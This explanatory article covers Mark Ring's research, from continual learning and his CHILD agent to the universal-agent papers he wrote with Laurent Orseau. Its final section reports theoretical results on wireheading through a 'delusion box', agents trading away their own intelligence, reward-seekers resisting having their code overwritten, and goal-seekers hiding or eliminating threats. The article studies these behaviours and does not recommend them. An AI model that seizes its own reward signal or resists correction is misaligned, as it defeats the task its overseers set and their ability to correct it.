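# Mark Ring: continual learning, self-modifying agents and knowledge as prediction

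## Mark Ring's career and the concepts behind his work

Mark Ring, who often publishes as Mark B. Ring, is an American artificial intelligence researcher. His best-known idea is continual learning, in which an agent (any program or robot that takes in information and acts on it) keeps building new skills on old ones with no final task. Ring (2016) wrote on his home page, last updated in May 2016, that all his research serves one question: if a designer can give an agent only a single algorithm at the start and must then leave it alone, what should go into that algorithm so that the agent will "continue to learn, develop and improve forever"?

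He has worked on that question mostly by building learning algorithms. In 2011 and 2012 he also wrote theoretical papers with Laurent Orseau about what agents with unlimited computing power would do if they could tamper with their own inputs, code or memory. The algorithms and the theory need different background, which follows the outline of his career.

### Posts from 1990 to 2016

Ring earned a master's degree in computer science at the University of Texas at Austin in 1990, according to the biography that Sony (2016) published when it invested in his company. He was still there when he wrote the 1992 conference paper *Learning Sequential Tasks by Incrementally Adding Higher Orders*, which lists the department's address. His doctoral thesis, *Continual Learning in Reinforcement Environments*, is dated August 1994.

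The Mathematics Genealogy Project lists Robert Francis Simmons, a pioneer of programs that answer questions in ordinary English, as Mark Bishop Ring's advisor. According to a University of Texas at Austin biography, Simmons supervised or co-supervised 24 dissertations, retired in 1994 and died that November. The biography does not mention Ring. The dates fit and the attribution is probably right, but it comes from a single database that takes corrections from the public.

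GMD, the German national research centre for information technology in Sankt Augustin, reissued Ring's thesis as a report in 1995. By April 1996 he was publishing in GMD's working-paper series. His 1997 paper *RCC Cannot Compute Certain FSA, Even with Arbitrary Transfer Functions* lists a GMD laboratory as his address.

Ring lists no papers for 1998 to 2004. The computer-science bibliography dblp, in its entry *Mark B. Ring*, adds only a 1998 book chapter, which reprints a 1997 article. Neither list shows where he was working during those years.

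Ring's next two papers appeared in 2005, when he was at the University of Alberta in Canada. He wrote *Toward a Formal Framework for Continual Learning*, a short workshop paper, alone. He wrote *Using Predictive Representations to Improve Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* with Eddie Rafols, Brian Tanner and Richard Sutton, a co-author of the standard reinforcement learning textbook. There is another gap in his publications from 2006 to 2010.

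Ring then had his most productive period, publishing nine papers in 2011 and four in 2012. Jürgen Schmidhuber, the German researcher known for his work on neural networks with memory, co-authored six of the thirteen. Ring's dblp entry lists IDSIA, the institute in Lugano, Switzerland, where Schmidhuber worked, among his affiliations but gives no dates, so placing him there in 2011 and 2012 is an inference from the joint papers. Ring published two more papers in 2013, both with Tom Schaul. In September 2015 he founded the company Cogitai with Peter Stone and Satinder Singh Baveja and became its chief executive. As of June 2025, dblp listed no paper by him later than 2013.

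Other people share the name Mark Ring, so it matters that every paper above appears in the list on his own page.

### Reward and Q-learning in a small maze

Most of Ring's algorithms belong to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. For example, an agent might be placed in a maze of five cells in a row, labelled A to E from west to east, with food in C. The agent starts at either end and can move west or east. It gets a reward of 1 when it reaches the food, which ends the run.

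At each time step the agent receives an observation and a reward and then chooses an action. Ring calls that triple a moment, and the series of all moments so far the agent's history. The agent looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the greatest expected return. The return is the sum of future rewards, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, food two moves away is worth 0.9 and food three moves away is worth 0.81.

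Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, finds a good policy without a map of the maze. The agent keeps a number Q(s, a) for each situation s and each action a. The number estimates the return from taking that action there and acting as well as possible afterwards. After every move the agent corrects the estimate with this rule:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · max Q(s′, a′))

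Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α (alpha) sets how far one experience moves the old estimate.

Suppose α = 0.5, every estimate starts at zero, and the agent walks from A to C three times. On the first walk, Q(A, east) stays at zero because the estimates at B are still zero, but the step from B into the food raises Q(B, east) to 0.5. On the second walk, Q(A, east) rises to 0.225 and Q(B, east) to 0.75. On the third, they reach 0.45 and 0.875. The value of the food spreads backwards through the maze one cell at a time, and with more walks the two estimates approach their correct values, 0.9 and 1.

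The agent also has to try actions that look bad, because some may turn out to be good. *A Study of Continual Learning Methods for Q-Learning* (2022) describes the usual method, ε-greedy (epsilon-greedy), in which the agent takes the action that looks best most of the time and a random one now and then. Trying different actions matters especially when the agent stores its estimates in a table, because each pair of situation and action has its own entry, which improves only when the agent tries that pair.

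If someone moves the food from C to E, the walls stay the same, but the correct value of nearly every move changes, and the best move in D changes from west to east. Ring noted in 2005 that small changes in where the rewards lie can cause large changes in the value estimates. This weakness bears directly on his question because an agent that learns forever will meet such changes repeatedly.

### Hidden state

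So far the agent has known which cell it is in. Suppose now that it can sense only the walls around it and any food in its cell. It can recognise A by the wall to the west and E by the wall to the east. B and D look the same, with walls to the north and south and openings on either side, but the food is east of B and west of D. Hidden state means that different places look the same to the agent, so its current input is not enough to choose the right move. A task is Markovian when the agent's current input is enough to predict the result of each action. Hidden state makes a task non-Markovian, the term Ring uses in his thesis.

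Q-learning on the raw observations can't produce the shortest route from both ends, because B and D share one entry in the table. If east has the higher estimate, the agent takes the shortest route from A, but from E it steps west to D, turns back east to E, and repeats. Each of these trips lowers the estimate for east, until west overtakes it. The agent then takes the shortest route from E but shuttles between A and B when it starts from A.

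In the mid-1990s the computer scientist R. Andrew McCallum reviewed several ways to handle this ambiguity. One is to avoid ambiguous places. Whitehead's Lion algorithm does this by setting the value of such a place so low that the agent never goes back. It needs a predictable world and a route to the goal with no ambiguous places. This maze has no such route, because every route to C passes through B or D. Another way is to accept the ambiguity and do as well as possible. An agent that tosses a coin whenever it sees a corridor will always find the food eventually, but it needs four moves on average when two would be enough.

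Memory solves the problem. If the agent remembers that its last observation was a wall to the west, it must be in B and should go east. One step of memory is enough in this maze, but in a longer corridor the useful observation might be ten or fifty steps back. Remembering everything would make the table far too large, because almost every history is new. Ring's first solution, which he later built into his thesis agent CHILD, was to extend the memory only where predictions fail without it.

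### Neural networks and catastrophic forgetting

A robot with a camera hardly ever sees exactly the same image twice, so a table is unsuitable. The usual replacement is a neural network, which turns the input into numbers, multiplies them by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes the sums on, often through several layers, to an output such as a Q estimate. The program learns by slightly adjusting the weights in whatever direction reduces the error. Similar inputs then give similar outputs, so the agent can make a sensible guess about a situation it has never met.

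The price is that different situations share the same weights. Consider the smallest possible network, with two inputs. The first is 1 if the agent sees a corridor, and the second is 1 if the walls are red. The output is the agent's preference for going east, where +1 means east and −1 means west:

output = w₁ · corridor + w₂ · red

In a grey maze where the corridor always leads east to the food, training settles on w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. The agent then moves to a red maze where the food lies west. The network's output there is +1 but should be −1. Both inputs are 1, so training lowers both weights equally, to w₁ = 0 and w₂ = −1, which solves the red maze. But the output in the grey maze is now 0, which indicates neither direction, although the grey maze hasn't changed.

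This is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier skills when a neural network learns something new. The network in the example could solve both mazes with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −2. Training misses that solution because it uses only the red maze, and nothing in it preserves what the network learned from the grey maze. Training on a mix of examples from both mazes would find the right weights. An agent that learns from its own life cannot count on such a mix, because its experiences come in the order they happen. The 2022 study of Q-learning uses a similar setting, where a simulated robot follows a line that is first straight, then includes a left curve, and finally has curves in both directions.

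An agent that used a table with separate entries for red and grey corridors would forget nothing in this example, but what it learned in one maze wouldn't help it in the next. Ring's question requires an agent to keep its old skills and also use them to learn new ones.

### Universal agents

In their papers, Ring and Orseau set these practical troubles aside and study universal agents. A universal agent is an idealised agent with unlimited computing power that weighs every computable environment consistent with its experience. The standard example is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, building on Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s.

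A universal agent starts with no knowledge of the maze. It considers every possible computer program as a candidate description of its environment. Each program takes the agent's actions as input and outputs observations and rewards. After every step, the agent keeps only the programs whose output matches its whole history.

Infinitely many programs always fit the agent's history, and their predictions differ. The agent gives each one a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. This favors simple explanations but leaves every explanation that fits with some weight. Suppose the agent has found food in C on all 1,000 runs so far. A 100-bit program that always puts food in C fits this history, and so does a 110-bit program that puts food in C for the first thousand runs and in A after that. The shorter program gets 1,024 times the weight of the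 longer one. If only these two were left, the agent would expect food in C on run 1,001 with a probability of about 99.9%.

To choose an action, the agent works out the value V of each possible action a after its history h:

V(h, a) = Σ P(o | h, a) · [ w(t, k) · u(hao) + max V(hao, a′) ]

The sum runs over every o the agent might perceive next, including any reward. P(o | h, a) is the probability of o according to the weighted programs, and hao is the history h with the new action a and perception o added. The maximum means that V is calculated as if the agent will choose the best action a′ at every later step. The agent takes the action with the highest V.

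The designer chooses two parts of the formula. The utility function u assigns a value to each history. In AIXI this value is the latest reward, but it could be almost anything, including a measure of how much the agent has learned. The horizon function w(t, k) sets how much weight an agent deciding at time t gives to utility at a later time k. It might be 1 for the next hundred steps and 0 afterwards, or shrink steadily, as discounting does in Q-learning. Without such a limit, the total could be infinite, and the agent could not compare its options.

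Hidden state is no special difficulty for such an agent. It reasons from its entire history and doesn't forget, so it can distinguish B from D as far as the paths that led to them differ. Although nobody can run AIXI, it is in a sense already an answer to Ring's question, because it is a single fixed algorithm that goes on learning forever.

Faster hardware would not solve the problem, because to know which programs fit, the agent would have to know whether a program that has produced nothing for a long time will ever produce its next output. That is a form of the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can solve it in general. Even with a short list of programs that always produce their next output, planning would take too much computation. The maze has two actions and four possible observations, so each step ahead multiplies the number of possible histories by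 eight, and twenty steps give about 10¹⁸ of them.

Theorists study universal agents because unlimited competence rules out one explanation for bad behaviour. A real robot that does something harmful may simply need more training, but if a universal agent acts badly, the fault most likely lies in its utility function or its situation. The formula also lets researchers prove things about agents whose inner workings nobody has yet designed. Ring described his work with Orseau as being about the safety of "infinitely powerful AI (and not-quite-so-powerful AI)". The less powerful kind is the harder case, because a proof about an unlimited agent does not automatically apply to a limited one, which may miss an opportunity that the ideal agent would certainly find.

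The formula also assumes that the agent does its computing outside the maze, and that nothing in the maze can alter its code, its memory or the observations on their way to it. No real machine is protected in this way, and in their papers Ring and Orseau examine what happens when parts of that protection are removed.

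## The thesis and the CHILD learning agent, 1991 to 2005

Ring's publications on hierarchies of behaviour begin with *Incremental Development of Complex Behaviors* (1991). One way to build new skills on old ones is to group actions. If an agent often turns left and then walks forward, "left, then forward" can become a single action, which larger actions can include. In *Two Methods for Hierarchy Learning in Reinforcement Environments* (1992), Ring reported that grouping "immediately encounters problems". A grouped action runs completely or not at all, which makes it hard to train by small adjustments, and the system had trouble when more than one group should have been active at once. He turned to a hierarchy of numbers for the transitions from one event to the next, which became Temporal Transition Hierarchies (TTH), the learning algorithm of his thesis.

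### Seven properties of a continual learner

In the thesis, Ring defined continual learning as "the constant development of complex behaviors with no final end in mind". His agent CHILD, whose name stands for Continual, Hierarchical, Incremental Learning and Development, was meant as a first example. Three years later Ring (1997), in *CHILD*, spelled the definition out as seven properties. A continual learner:

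1. is an autonomous agent, which senses, acts and responds to rewards;
2. can learn tasks that depend on context, where earlier observations affect what it should do now;
3. learns behaviours and skills while it solves its tasks;
4. learns incrementally, at every time step and with no fixed training set;
5. learns hierarchically, so that it can later build on and modify what it learns now;
6. is a black box, which its trainers influence only through its senses, actions and rewards;
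7. has no ultimate, final task.

The seven properties don't require an agent to remember everything. It has to keep old skills if new ones are to build on them, but it could lose a skill it never needs again and still have all seven. Much of the later argument about the term depends on this point.

### How Temporal Transition Hierarchies work

A TTH network starts very small. It has one input for each thing the agent can sense and one output for each thing it can do or predict, with no layers in between. Each output is a weighted sum of the current senses:

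output i at time t = Σ ŵᵢⱼ(t) · sⱼ(t)

Here sⱼ(t) is the value of sense j, and ŵᵢⱼ(t) is the weight from that sense to output i. In an ordinary network the weight would be a stored number, w. In TTH a weight can also have a higher-level unit, l, which adjusts it from moment to moment:

ŵᵢⱼ(t) = wᵢⱼ + lᵢⱼ(t − 1)

The unit's value is itself a weighted sum of the senses from one time step earlier, so what the agent sensed a moment ago changes how it responds to what it senses now. The weights into that unit can have units of their own, which use the senses from two steps back, and each further level adds another step of memory.

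Each higher-level unit adjusts a weight, and its error is the change the learning rule has just made to that weight. If training keeps raising the weight after one input and lowering it after another, the unit learns to make those corrections in advance. Because signals never loop back through the network, training doesn't require tracing errors backwards through time, a computationally intensive method that recurrent networks (networks with such loops) usually need.

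The network builds a new unit when a weight is under pressure in both directions. For every weight it keeps two running averages. One is the average change, in which ups and downs cancel. The other is the average size of the changes, in which they don't. It adds a unit when:

average size of changes > Θ · |average change| + ε

In the 1997 paper, Θ (theta) is 0.56 and ε is 0.11. This ε is unrelated to the one in ε-greedy exploration. Suppose a weight rises by 0.2 at every step. The average change and the average size of the changes are both 0.2, so the threshold is 0.56 × 0.2 + 0.11 = 0.222. Since 0.2 is below the threshold, the network builds nothing, which is sensible because the weight is still moving toward a better value. If the changes instead alternate between +0.2 and −0.2, their average size is still 0.2, but the average change is close to zero. The threshold falls to about 0.11,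 and the network builds a unit.

The test is a rule of thumb. With these settings, a weight that kept moving in one direction by more than 0.25 a step would also get a unit, even though it was not being pulled in opposite directions. That should be uncommon, because a weight moving that fast soon reaches its target value.

The units let the agent use earlier inputs to choose its next move, as in the second of Ring's test mazes. Each place in the maze gives the agent a number as its input, but the agent should move east at one place with the input "9" and west at another. It can resolve this hidden state by remembering whether the previous input was "12".

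A simplified example has a single output, where +1 means east and −1 means west, and a learning rate of 0.2. (CHILD has an output for each move, which estimates the return as in Q-learning.) East is the correct move after a "12", and west is correct otherwise. While the weight from "9" is near zero, visits to one place push it up by about 0.2 and visits to the other push it down by about as much. The weight can't settle, so the network builds a unit for it. The new unit can then learn an incoming weight of +2 from "12" while the original weight falls to −1. After a "12", the effective weight is −1 + 2 = +1, so the agent goes east. After any other input, the unit contributes nothing and the agent goes west.

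If "12" didn't resolve the ambiguity either, training would push the weight from "12" into the new unit both up and down, and that weight would get a unit of its own. On his home page, *Not Actual Size*, Ring (2016) claimed that TTH was the first learning method of its type to lengthen its memory in this selective way "to resolve contradictions".

### Early tests on sequences

Ring first tested the algorithm on predicting sequences, without any rewards. One test used the Reber grammar, a small set of rules that generates strings of letters. The network had to predict which letters could come next, which it could not do from the current letter alone. Ring reported in his 1992 conference paper that his network learned to do this after an average of 206 strings. The published figures for two kinds of recurrent network were 20,000 and 25,000 strings.

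Another test used pairs of sequences in which the opening letter, X or Y, reappeared after a gap. With a gap of ten letters, a standard recurrent network had not learned the task after 10,000 training sets. A network that Michael Mozer had designed for long delays needed 1,630, and Ring's network needed 12.

These margins are very large, but Ring qualified them. He called the tasks "tiny tests" and said he had customised the settings for each. He took the rival figures from other people's papers, one of which used a slightly stricter standard for success than his. The tests also suit TTH unusually well, because in each the missing information lies a short, fixed distance back. They show that the algorithm can find such information very quickly, which is most of what CHILD needed it to do.

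### The nine mazes

To test continual learning, Ring measured whether old skills helped agents learn new ones. He built a series of nine mazes that grew from 12 states to 60 and contained more and more ambiguous inputs. In one condition, 100 new agents learned each maze from scratch. In the other, 100 agents started in the first maze and worked through to the ninth, keeping their networks, with every weight and unit they had acquired, from one maze to the next.

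By the ninth maze, the agents that carried their skills over had used, in total, about a third of the training that agents starting from scratch needed. Two of the agents that carried their skills over failed, compared with five of those that started from scratch. Ring left the failures out of the averages.

Ring tuned the scratch agents' learning settings separately for each maze but didn't do the same for the carried-over agents, which put them at a disadvantage. Leaving out the failures probably also made the scratch agents look better, since they had more of them. On the other hand, Ring designed the mazes and chose their order, and each new maze resembled the earlier ones. The result is good evidence that CHILD can reuse skills when a teacher arranges the lessons well, but it is little evidence of how CHILD would do if the lessons came in no particular order.

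Ring also checked how much the agents had forgotten by sending them back to the first maze after the ninth. They needed about 20% of the training steps they had originally used there, and two thirds of the agents needed none. However, they performed 20% worse in tests than before.

That is much milder than catastrophic forgetting, and TTH's design may explain why. A new unit starts with all its incoming weights at zero, so at first it changes nothing. It then learns to adjust a single weight in particular contexts. In the thesis, Ring credited CHILD's success to this ability to amend an old skill in the same way that the agent built it. But the old weights also keep changing with every new maze, which may explain the missing 20%.

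### What CHILD could not do

The most basic limit Ring stated is on memory. A network with three levels of units can use input from at most three steps back. It can always add another level, but it cannot retain a fact for an unknown length of time. For example, an agent may see a sign at the entrance of a building showing which door to take on the top floor. If the walk upstairs takes twenty steps one day and fifty the next, the agent needs separate units for each delay. Ring had already noted in 1992 that a chain of units built to bridge one delay does not generalise to another. His network also needed more units for longer gaps, building 10 for a gap of two letters and 49 for a gap of 24.

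TTH can also build far more units than it needs. No amount of context will predict a random event, but the weights involved are still pushed both up and down, so the network keeps adding units. The Reber grammar includes random choices, so Ring had to limit the network to 40 units.

CHILD's remaining limit is that it gains from earlier tasks only if they contain pieces of the later ones. Someone has to choose a helpful order, unless the tasks arrive in one by chance.

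Ring returned to the memory problem in 2011 with Recurrent Transition Hierarchies, which he presented at a workshop of the AAAI artificial intelligence conference. Unlike TTH, a recurrent network feeds some of its own results back in at later steps, so it can retain a piece of information for as long as it is useful. The workshop paper's subtitle is "A general overview", and no later paper in Ring's list has the algorithm in its title. There is no public record of whether he tested it on anything as demanding as a long series of tasks.

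### The 2005 framework

By 2005 Ring had moved from building a particular agent to asking what problem such an agent solves. His workshop paper that year combined reinforcement learning with transfer, the reuse of what a program has learned in one task to learn another. Researchers in the two areas had mostly ignored each other's work. Those in reinforcement learning usually assumed a world that does not change, while those in transfer mostly studied programs that learn from labelled examples and take no actions.

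Ring described transfer in terms of shared parts. Suppose the right answers for task a come from a function fᵃ that breaks down into a set of simpler functions Fᵃ and a rule for combining them. Task b has its own set, Fᵇ. Transfer from a to b is possible when the two sets overlap:

Fᵃ ∩ Fᵇ ≠ ∅

For instance, if the food in a maze moves, the function that predicts where each corridor leads stays the same, so the agent can reuse it.

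Reinforcement learning doesn't fit this scheme neatly, because even a small change in the rewards can alter nearly every value estimate. The agent could keep a separate map of the world and recalculate the values whenever the rewards changed. Ring objected that the world may also change in predictable ways, which such a map represents poorly. He therefore gave up the Markov decision process (MDP), the usual starting point of reinforcement learning, which is a model with fixed rules and states that can recur.

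In its place he put the agent's whole history and a probability distribution, D, over everything that might follow:

D(ξ | h, π)

This is the probability of a future ξ (xi), given the history h and the policy π (pi) that the agent will follow. The agent should choose the policy with the greatest expected return under D. It doesn't know D, so it continually fits a model to its history, uses the model to predict the reward from different policies, and improves its policy.

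Every pass through the cycle produces a slightly different model. If fᵗ is the model at time t, with parts Fᵗ, Ring expected that in a world with some structure the parts would overlap from one moment to the next:

Fᵗ ∩ Fᵗ⁺¹ ≠ ∅

Learning then becomes what Ring called continual transfer, in which the source is everything the agent has seen and the target may be new at every step. The idea of a separate "task" largely disappears. He expected that the agent would only "in simple cases" keep every part it had ever found. The seven properties don't require perfect retention either.

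The paper contains no experiment, and Ring left open how the agent should fit its model, which is nearly all of the difficulty. The framework is best read as a statement of the problem, which CHILD had partly answered eleven years earlier.

### How the meaning of the term changed

Much of the research called continual learning has addressed a narrower problem than Ring's. *Dissecting Continual Learning a Structural and Data Analysis* (2023), a doctoral thesis, credits Ring with coining the term but defines it as learning incrementally "without forgetting previously acquired knowledge". Another thesis, *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), gives the learner a finite series of tasks and requires it to retain the earlier ones as it learns each new one, whereas Ring's definition rules out an end.

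Measurement probably had a lot to do with this. Training a network on ten tasks and retesting it on the first is much easier than scoring an agent on whether its skills are becoming more complex. In *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023) noted that the most common measure is accuracy on tasks the learner has already seen. They proposed scoring an agent by its average reward over an unlimited future, given limited computing power. Forgetting something that will never matter again does not lower that score, so CHILD's 20% loss in the first maze would be a fault only if the agent was going to need that maze again.

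*Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020) follows Ring closely. It opens with his 1997 definition and describes an autonomous agent that learns over "an endless stream of tasks". It then gives seven desirable properties of its own. Three nearly repeat Ring's: learning skills while solving tasks, learning without a fixed training set, and learning behaviours that the agent can build on later. The list drops learning from context and being a black box. It adds, among others, quick adaptation to change and the retention of earlier abilities, which addresses the concern with forgetting. But Khetarpal and colleagues doubted that an agent must stay good at everything it once learned, since a person who played tennis as a child may not play well decades later without practice.

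In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) gave a more exact definition, under which a problem is one of continual reinforcement learning "if the best agents never stop learning". They credited Ring's thesis with first exploring the problem. One of them, Satinder Singh, had founded Cogitai with Ring.

One way to make "never stop learning" precise is to start with a basis, a chosen set of simple, fixed ways of behaving. For a neural network, the basis might be every possible setting of its weights. Any agent outside the basis can then be described as switching between members of it as the agent's history grows. An agent has stopped learning if it eventually behaves like one member forever; otherwise it is a continual learner relative to that basis. The problem is a continual one when every optimal agent is a continual learner.

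Abel and colleagues give the example of a world that switches at random among ten sets of rules, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching at each step. The agent gets no sign of which set is in force. One Q-learning agent kept its learning rate at 0.1 throughout. Another gradually reduced its rate to zero, as is standard when an agent is looking for a final answer. Over 250 runs, the agent that kept learning earned more reward, a result they called unsurprising.

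Awkwardly, this definition allows the same agent to be a continual learner relative to one basis but not another. Abel and colleagues accepted the point but replied that the choice of basis is rarely arbitrary in practice, because the available hardware and the network's design determine which behaviours an agent can have at any one time.

From Ring's point of view, a bigger gap is that the Q-learning agent in Abel and colleagues' example never builds on what it has learned. It keeps learning, but after every switch it has to overwrite its old estimates, and nothing in the algorithm makes the hundredth switch easier than the first. Abel and colleagues captured Ring's seventh property, the absence of a final task, but left out the fifth, the hierarchy of skills. From his 2005 paper they took the generality of its environments, which can depend on the agent's entire history.

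That part of Ring's work has held up well. In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Bowling and Elelimy (2025) argued that MDPs are the wrong foundation for the subject and that researchers should start from histories, much as Ring had done twenty years earlier. They also noted that continual reinforcement learning still has no agreed definition.

Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) also return to Ring's hierarchy in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, which begins from his account of complex behaviour built on earlier skills. They list ten desirable properties, including plans made from reusable smaller plans and a single uninterrupted life in which nobody tells the agent where one task ends and another begins. They argue that lifelong learning requires an agent to avoid forgetting and remain able to learn, but that these abilities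 are not sufficient. They knew of no published evaluation in which one agent had shown all ten together.

Researchers who work with language models now use the term "continual learning" more loosely. Under the definition in *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), an agent built on a language model can learn continually by changing the model's weights, updating the memories and written skills it keeps outside the model, or doing both. The agent can therefore count as a continual learner even if its neural network doesn't change.

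## Wireheading, self-modification and survival: the papers with Laurent Orseau, 2011 to 2012

Ring wrote his four papers on universal agents with Laurent Orseau, then at AgroParisTech in Paris. AIXI and similar agents compute safely outside the environment, and Ring and Orseau removed that protection in stages. They exposed the agent's code and observations in two papers from 2011, then its memory and finally the computation itself in two more from 2012.

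The 2011 papers appeared at AGI-11, a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Together they won the $1,000 Solomonoff AGI Theory Prize. The organisers described them on AGI-11's *Prizes* page as important steps towards connecting the abstract theory with building real systems.

### The Simpleton Gambit

In *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents*, Orseau and Ring (2011) split the agent into two parts. One is its code, which exists in the world and can change. The other is an imaginary computer that runs the code instantly, however long the calculation. At every step the code produces an action and the code for the next step, usually a copy of itself.

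At first, only the agent can see or change its code. Orseau and Ring argued that such an agent has no reason to make itself worse. It predicts what any replacement code would do and judges the results by its current utility function, so code that made bad choices would get a low score. If a very simple rule happened to be best, the agent could follow it without rewriting itself.

This changes once the environment can read the agent's code, because rewards can then depend on that code as well as on the agent's actions. Orseau and Ring illustrated the problem with the Simpleton Gambit. A scientist you trust completely offers you an operation that will make you happy forever but leave you "as intelligent as a stone". The operation has a small chance of going wrong. An artificial agent is offered the maximum reward at every future step if it replaces its code with a program that always takes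 the same action.

A reward-seeking agent values intelligence only for the reward it brings, so it accepts the offer once it thinks the offer is likely enough to be genuine. If the offer is a fraud, the agent is by then a simpleton and can do nothing about it. But an agent that always refuses loses just as badly when the offer is real, so no reward-seeking agent can do best in every environment.

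The gambit also undermines the usual test of a universal agent, which compares its choices with those of an ideal agent that has the same history and knows the true environment. If the agent turns itself into a simpleton on the first step, the ideal agent must share that history, so it becomes a simpleton too. The two make the same choices from then on, so the agent makes no mistakes by this test. Orseau and Ring looked for a better test but found none without problems.

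One agent, the survival agent, always refuses to change its code, whatever it is offered in return, because its only aim is to keep the original code. Its utility is 1 at each step if the code is unchanged and 0 if it isn't.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, next gave the agent control over its own observations. Their delusion box stands for any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. Each action now has two parts. One is an ordinary action in the world, and the other is a small program, d, which the box applies to whatever the world sends back:

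observation received = d(observation sent)

To begin with, d changes nothing. But an agent in the five-cell maze could stay in A and set the box to turn every observation into food with a reward of 1. This is wireheading, in which an agent seizes control of its own reward signal instead of doing the task the reward was meant to encourage. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had already made a similar argument about AIXI, according to GreaterWrong's *Delusion Box* entry. Ring and Orseau went further by comparing four kinds of agent, which differ only in their utility and horizon functions:

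- The reward-seeking agent's utility is its latest reward, between 0 and 1. It adds up the rewards it expects over a fixed number of steps.
- The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal, which can happen only once. Each step of delay halves the value.
- The prediction-seeking agent gets 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation and 0 when it doesn't.
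- The knowledge-seeking agent's utility is minus the total weight of the environments that still fit its history, so it gains by ruling environments out. It counts only the result at a fixed distance in the future.

For the reward-seeker, Ring and Orseau worked out how confident the agent must be before it uses the box. Let P be the probability it gives to the existence of a box, and r the average reward it expects per step if a box exists but it doesn't use it. If the agent uses the box, it gets 1 per step where the box is real and, at worst, nothing where it isn't. If it leaves the box alone, it gets r where there is a box and, at best, 1 where there is none:

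value of using the box ≥ P · 1

value of not using it ≤ P · r + (1 − P) · 1 = 1 − P · (1 − r)

Using the box is certainly better when P is greater than 1 − P · (1 − r), which rearranges to:

P > 1 / (2 − r)

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box will therefore use it by the time it is about 67% sure that the box exists. With an average reward of 0.9, the figure is about 91%. The threshold rises with the reward the agent expects to earn honestly, but it stays below 100% unless that reward is already the maximum. The Simpleton Gambit leads to the same formula, with P as the probability that the offer is genuine.

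The bound rests on assumptions that strongly favour not using the box. It assumes that an agent loses all its reward if it tries to use a box that isn't there, and that it would have earned the maximum by not trying. Ring and Orseau claimed only that the agent uses the box "no later than" this point. If a failed attempt lost no reward, any probability above zero would be enough. They also assumed that the agent had already explored enough to make P as high as the argument needs, which a real system might never do.

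The goal-seeker uses the box because its goal is a condition on what it observes. Suppose the box can display the right observations in three steps, while reaching the goal without it takes ten. Each extra step halves the value, so the box is the better choice when P exceeds 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8%. The prediction-seeker sets the box to output something monotonous and then predicts it perfectly. It makes fewer mistakes discovering that the box exists than it would learning the complicated world behind it.

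The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to overwrite what they see, and so blind themselves, whereas the reward-seeker can change the reward and leave the rest of the observation alone.

The knowledge-seeker has little use for the box. It learns nothing new from an output it programmed itself, because every environment with a box in it predicts the same output. It needs real observations to rule out more environments. Ring and Orseau claimed that the best possible knowledge-seeker "will not consistently use" the box, which allows for occasional use.

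### When the environment can overwrite the code

So far the agents have risked nothing by deluding themselves. In the second half of the paper, the environment can change the agent's code as well as read it. A reward-seeker with a working delusion box already gets the maximum reward and can lose it only if something alters its code. Ring and Orseau argued that the best possible reward-seeker would then behave exactly like a survival agent.

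Ring and Orseau made the argument for a special case in which only two programs can ever run. One is the original agent, which sets the box to report a reward of 1 if it behaves optimally. The other is a simpleton that always takes the same action and sets the box to report 0. The reward is therefore 1 when the original code is in place and 0 when it isn't. This matches the survival agent's utility function, so the original agent chooses the same actions as the survival agent.

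The result applies only to an optimal agent that already knows its environment. Ring and Orseau thought it reasonable to expect a learning agent to eventually behave the same way, but they did not prove it. They presented most of their results as "statements" backed by "arguments", and reserved the words "theorem" and "proof" for more rigorous work.

The assumption about the replacement program matters most. If the new program also set the box to report 1, the reward would continue, and the original agent, which protects its code only to keep the reward coming, would have no reason to resist being overwritten. A survival agent would still resist. The two also differ in the Simpleton Gambit, where a reward-seeker will give up its code for a good enough reward and a survival agent never will.

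In practice the two would often go together. People who found a robot feeding itself rewards would probably want to switch it off or reprogram it, and either would end the rewards. The argument is a good reason to expect a capable wireheading agent to resist correction, although it doesn't show that every reward-seeker wants to survive.

The goal-seekers and prediction-seekers face a harder choice, because an agent that has blinded itself can't see threats coming. Ring and Orseau suggested that a goal-seeker might first look for a safe state in which to use the box. It could reach one by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating.

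A knowledge-seeker also has to protect its code, since it needs its intelligence to choose informative actions, but it must keep learning about the real world as well. Ring and Orseau concluded that the knowledge-seeker might be the best design for an AGI.

Their standard was whether an agent behaves as its designers specified, not whether it is safe for people. The knowledge-seeker's utility function gives no weight to people, so the agent values a destructive experiment as much as a gentle one that rules out the same environments. The agent also does badly on the earlier test. Orseau and Ring had argued in the Simpleton Gambit paper that a knowledge-seeker would turn itself into a simpleton if that were the only way to get complex, informative observations.

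In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) developed the idea alone and proved that, for some horizon functions, the agent's exploration becomes optimal in the long run. The proof supports the claim that the agent does what it was designed to do, but it has no bearing on whether anyone should want such an agent.

### Memory and computation inside the world

In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012), Orseau and Ring asked whether an agent could trust its own memory if the environment could alter it. The agent can sometimes detect a forgery by checking whether it would have taken the recorded actions, but the environment can easily defeat this check. It could let the agent act for 100 steps, erase the last 50, change the last remaining observation, and let the agent continue from there. The agent would have taken every action on record, so the check finds nothing wrong, and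 the environment can repeat the process forever.

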